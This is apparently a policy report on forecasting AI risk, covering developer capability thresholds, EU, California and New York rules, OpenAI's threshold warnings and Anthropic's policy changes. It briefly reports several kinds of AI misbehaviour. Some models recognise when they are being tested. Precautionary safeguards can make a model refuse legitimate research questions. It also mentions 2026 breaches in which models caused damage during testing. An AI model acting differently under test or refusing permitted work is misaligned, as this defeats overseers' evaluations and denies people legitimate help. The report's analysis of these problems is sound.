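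Many risk questions also concern very unlikely events, and ordinary tournaments provide little evidence of how well a forecaster predicts those. A tournament made up entirely of such questions could test this skill. Suppose a system gives each of 300 unrelated events a 0.1% chance when the true chance is 1%. About three of the events would be expected to happen, with only a 5% chance that none would. A few hundred questions about rare accidents, bankruptcies and equipment failures could therefore reveal a tenfold error, though a system that passed might still be wrong about an AI catastrophe.

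## How developers and regulators use risk forecasts

Most leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, which describe what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Usually, if a model reaches a certain level of capability, called a capability threshold, the developer must have specific safeguards in place before releasing it, and sometimes before developing it further. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can use the model, and security against theft of the model.

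*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds that developers have set for cyber attacks. Amazon's threshold is a model that would let someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking find valuable new flaws in software and automate attacks on them. Google's is a model that helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Meta starts from outcomes, such as large-scale fraud, while xAI had only a "basic refusal policy" for cyber misuse. None of these descriptions contains a number, and Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that developers can tell when they are getting close to one.

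### Starting early enough

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that wants them ready on time has to start work before any model reaches the threshold, which means estimating when one will. In principle, a developer could follow the rule without forecasting, by testing each finished model and holding it back until the safeguards were ready. But competitors keep releasing models in the meantime, and the developer's own staff may already be using the model.

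Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours and the safeguards take nine months to build. (The thresholds above are not stated in hours, but hours make the arithmetic simple.) If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows almost fivefold in nine months, so work has to start when the horizon is about 8 hours. The developer also has to allow for the gap between tests, because a model may pass the 8-hour mark the day after a test. The level at which to start work is therefore:

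starting level = threshold / 2^((L + T)/d)

L is the time needed to build the safeguards, T is the time between tests and d is the doubling time. With tests six months apart, the developer should start building the safeguards when it measures a horizon of about 3 hours. If the horizon doubles only every seven months, the developer can wait until it measures a horizon of about 9 hours. The next table shows how much the horizon grows between tests.

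| Time between tests | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

A developer deciding when to start work on safeguards needs more than a single best guess at when a model will reach the threshold. If the median forecast is nine months and the safeguards take nine months, starting now would still leave an even chance of being late. Suppose starting now costs an extra $20 million and being late would cost $200 million. Starting now is worthwhile if waiting would raise the chance of being late by more than 10 percentage points. To estimate that increase, the developer needs to know how likely the early dates are.

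### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Developers can meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice. One part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, explicitly requires signatories to forecast. For each major risk, they define tiers of model capability, including at least one that their current model has not reached. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can use surveys or joint forecasts with other developers, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) has published a sample framework based mainly on the code, with a section for these timelines.

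Other parts of the chapter also require developers to look ahead. If they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding. They must also include a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment and for how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer whose models have repeatedly reached tiers earlier than it predicted would therefore have to consider a wider margin.

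Signatories must also model each systemic risk and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may express the estimate as a range of percentages and euros or as a label such as "moderate". A Brier score can't be calculated from a label, and two developers might use the same label for risks that differ a hundredfold.

California's SB 53 is mainly about the models a developer already has. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyber attack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers must describe how they set thresholds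 for capabilities that could pose such a risk and how they test models against those thresholds. They publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They also send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, calls the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two laws identical. The wording differs slightly, because New York's act requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each item.

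| Requirement | EU code | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Set capability thresholds | Yes, including one not yet reached | Yes |
| Assess the risk from a current model | Yes, with probability and severity | Yes, in no set form |
| Estimate when a later model will reach the next threshold | Yes | No |
| Review the framework | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |

An assessment of catastrophic risk is partly a forecast, because the harm has not happened yet. But it can accurately describe today's model without helping to predict the risks of the next one. Quarterly summaries would help a regulator follow the trend if they all used the same tests, but neither law requires them to.

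In a later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues see the two state laws as part of a move toward measurable risk thresholds. This reading goes somewhat beyond the text of the laws. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion define how large a harm has to be, but neither law sets a maximum probability for it, so developers could report a yearly chance of 0.01% or 5% without exceeding any legal limit.

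Regulators also need forecasts to decide which developers to regulate. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led drafting of the EU chapter assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed that threshold within a few years. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state's definitions.

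The same experts doubted that the AI Office, which supervises these developers, could make good use of forecasts. In their statement accompanying the code, they complained that nobody at the office was responsible for tracking the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the office's work. They recommended a foresight unit. Without one, the office might file a developer's estimate of its next tier without checking whether the last estimate was right.

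### OpenAI's three warnings

OpenAI has publicly warned of three threshold crossings before announcing them. Its framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. In cybersecurity, one way to reach High is to automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, according to Jackson and colleagues' comparison. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

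In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models could reach the High level in biology. In July, it classified ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a web browser and other software, as High as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In December, it said it was planning as if each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* classified that model as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

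| Threshold | Public warning | Classification | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | June 2025 | July 2025 | About 4 weeks |
| High, cybersecurity | December 2025 | February 2026 | About 8 weeks |
| Critical, cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days |

OpenAI may have started preparing long before it warned the public, so the table shows how much notice everyone else had. Four to eight weeks is enough for a company to brief officials or a hospital to install overdue software updates, but much too short for a government to pass a law on DNA screening or a power company to replace old equipment.

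A classification followed each warning, but the warnings are hard to score as forecasts. None gave a probability with a date, and "cannot rule out" could mean a 5% chance or a 95% chance. OpenAI also decides on the classification itself, and a precautionary classification is easier to predict than a real crossing of the threshold, especially for the company that will make it. Outsiders had less information, and most of AI Digest's forecasters had thought the higher weapons rating of 2025 unlikely.

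Precautionary classification partly replaces forecasting. A developer that applies safeguards as soon as it can't rule out a dangerous capability does not have to know exactly when a model acquires it. The drawback is that a model that turns out to be harmless may refuse researchers' legitimate questions. The approach also works only if the safeguards are ready. When OpenAI gave its August warning, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, so at least some of that work had been going on without those controls.

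About seven months separated OpenAI's High and Critical levels in cybersecurity. At the rate AISI had estimated in February 2026, the cyber time horizon would almost triple over that period. But OpenAI does not define Critical in hours, so to predict its date from the trend, a forecaster would first have had to judge what length of task a model must be able to complete before it can break into well-protected systems unaided.

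The 2026 breaches during tests also show that a model can do damage before its developer decides whether to release it. A forecast meant to prevent such damage has to estimate when a model inside the company will first have the capability to cause it, which may be months before public release.

### Anthropic's reports and its research threshold

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models with their current safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. A forecast that safeguards will be late is therefore less certain to lead to a pause than it was under the old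 policy.

A Risk Report can cover things that a capability threshold leaves out, such as how well safeguards work. But it mainly describes the present, whereas OpenAI's warnings concerned models the public had not yet seen. To assess next year's risk, a reader has to combine the latest Risk Report with a projection of capabilities and the Roadmap, and judge whether the planned safeguards will be ready in time.

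Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, allowed a forecast to trigger its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold was two years of average progress in a single year, either observed or projected, with the average taken from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, a measure that combines computing power with more efficient methods, grew about 35-fold a year over that period. Reaching the threshold therefore required an increase of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year.

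METR's October 2026 review shows that even a numerical threshold of this kind is hard to apply. METR found that the pace of progress had doubled, but this may not meet the threshold because METR used test results instead of effective compute, and a later baseline period. METR suspected that progress in that period was slow. If it was a fifth below the 2018–2024 average, a doubling would be only 1.6 times that average.

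Crossing this threshold would also make forecasts for the other thresholds less reliable. If faster research cut the doubling time from four months to two, a nine-month project to build safeguards would span four and a half doublings instead of two and a quarter, and a developer that had started on time under the old trend would finish late.

### Limits on capability or limits on risk

Some researchers want developers and regulators to set limits on estimated risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI objects that existing frameworks set thresholds for capabilities rather than risk. It adds that capabilities that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Jackson and colleagues argue in the workshop paper that a capability threshold can't show whether its safeguards are strong enough for the danger.

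Aviation is the usual model for setting limits on AI risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. An equivalent limit for AI might be a chance of less than 0.1% per year that a model contributes to more than $1 billion in damage. The developer could meet the limit by making the model less capable, restricting access or improving its safeguards, whichever was cheapest.

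Engineers check whether an aircraft meets the aviation limit by calculating its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, which they can test. Counting crashes alone would take too long. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for a century without a failure of the kind the limit covers to show with 95% confidence that the rate was low enough. The nearest equivalent for AI is a causal risk model, but many of its inputs are experts' guesses about attackers.

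A risk limit is hard to enforce when estimates of the risk differ widely. If the limit is a 0.1% chance per year, and a developer estimates 0.02% while an outside group estimates 0.5%, a regulator would have no good way to decide who was right. The developer also benefits from a low estimate and could reach one without saying anything plainly false. For example, if a risk model multiplies five uncertain inputs, choosing a value 30% lower for each reduces the result to about a sixth of what it was.

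Capability thresholds are easier to check because an outside evaluator can run the same test on the same model. They are far from perfect, because models become too capable for existing tests and sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and phrases such as "meaningful uplift" leave a lot to the developer's judgement. But more testing can often settle whether a model can break into a simulated network, while it would do little to settle how many criminals will try to use the model.

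The drawback of relying on capability thresholds alone is that someone still has to decide where to set them. A developer that releases a model just below a threshold accepts some risk on the public's behalf, usually without stating how much. The EU code largely leaves developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk, which they must justify, whereas in aviation a public authority sets the limit.

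### Using both

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler and colleagues propose that developers use limits on risk to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. Developers can then test whether a model requires safeguards, and use the risk estimate to explain why they set the threshold where they did.

Suppose a regulator allows an expected $100 million in yearly damage from one kind of cyber attack. A risk model gives expected damage of $30 million for an AI model that scores 40% on a benchmark, $80 million at 60% and $250 million at 80%. If these estimates are accurate, the regulator could set a threshold of 60% and require extra safeguards for any model that scores higher. If they could be too low by a factor of three, the threshold should be 40%, because the expected damage could be $90 million at 40%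 and $240 million at 60%. An evaluator could check a model's score without having to agree with the developer about how many gangs carry out such attacks.

Developers can also use the risk estimate to decide when to change the threshold. If firms begin fixing software flaws so quickly that losses fall by two-thirds, the same calculation would allow a score of 60%. If there are more criminals than the experts thought, the threshold should come down. A developer under commercial pressure will find reasons to raise a threshold more readily than reasons to lower it. It should therefore state in advance what evidence would justify either change, and an outside party should check that evidence.

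A regulator could still enforce a risk limit directly in clear cases. If the limit is 0.1% and credible estimates range from 1% to 20%, even the lowest estimate is ten times the limit, so the regulator could act without knowing which is right. If the estimates range from 0.02% to 0.5%, some fall below the limit and others above it, and the regulator would fall back on the capability threshold. It would have to decide beforehand whose estimates count as credible, because otherwise a single very low estimate could block any action.

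The EU code already has most of the parts of such a system. It defines its tiers by capabilities but lets them include risk estimates, and it requires developers to estimate probability and severity and add a safety margin. But it sets no common limit, and developers can give their risk estimates in words instead of numbers. If the code required a numerical range, the AI Office could compare developers' estimates for similar models and ask why they differ, though the requirement would not make the estimates accurate. The Office could also record when each developer expected to reach its next tier and when it did. This record would become useful within a few years if models keep crossing thresholds as often as they did in 2026.
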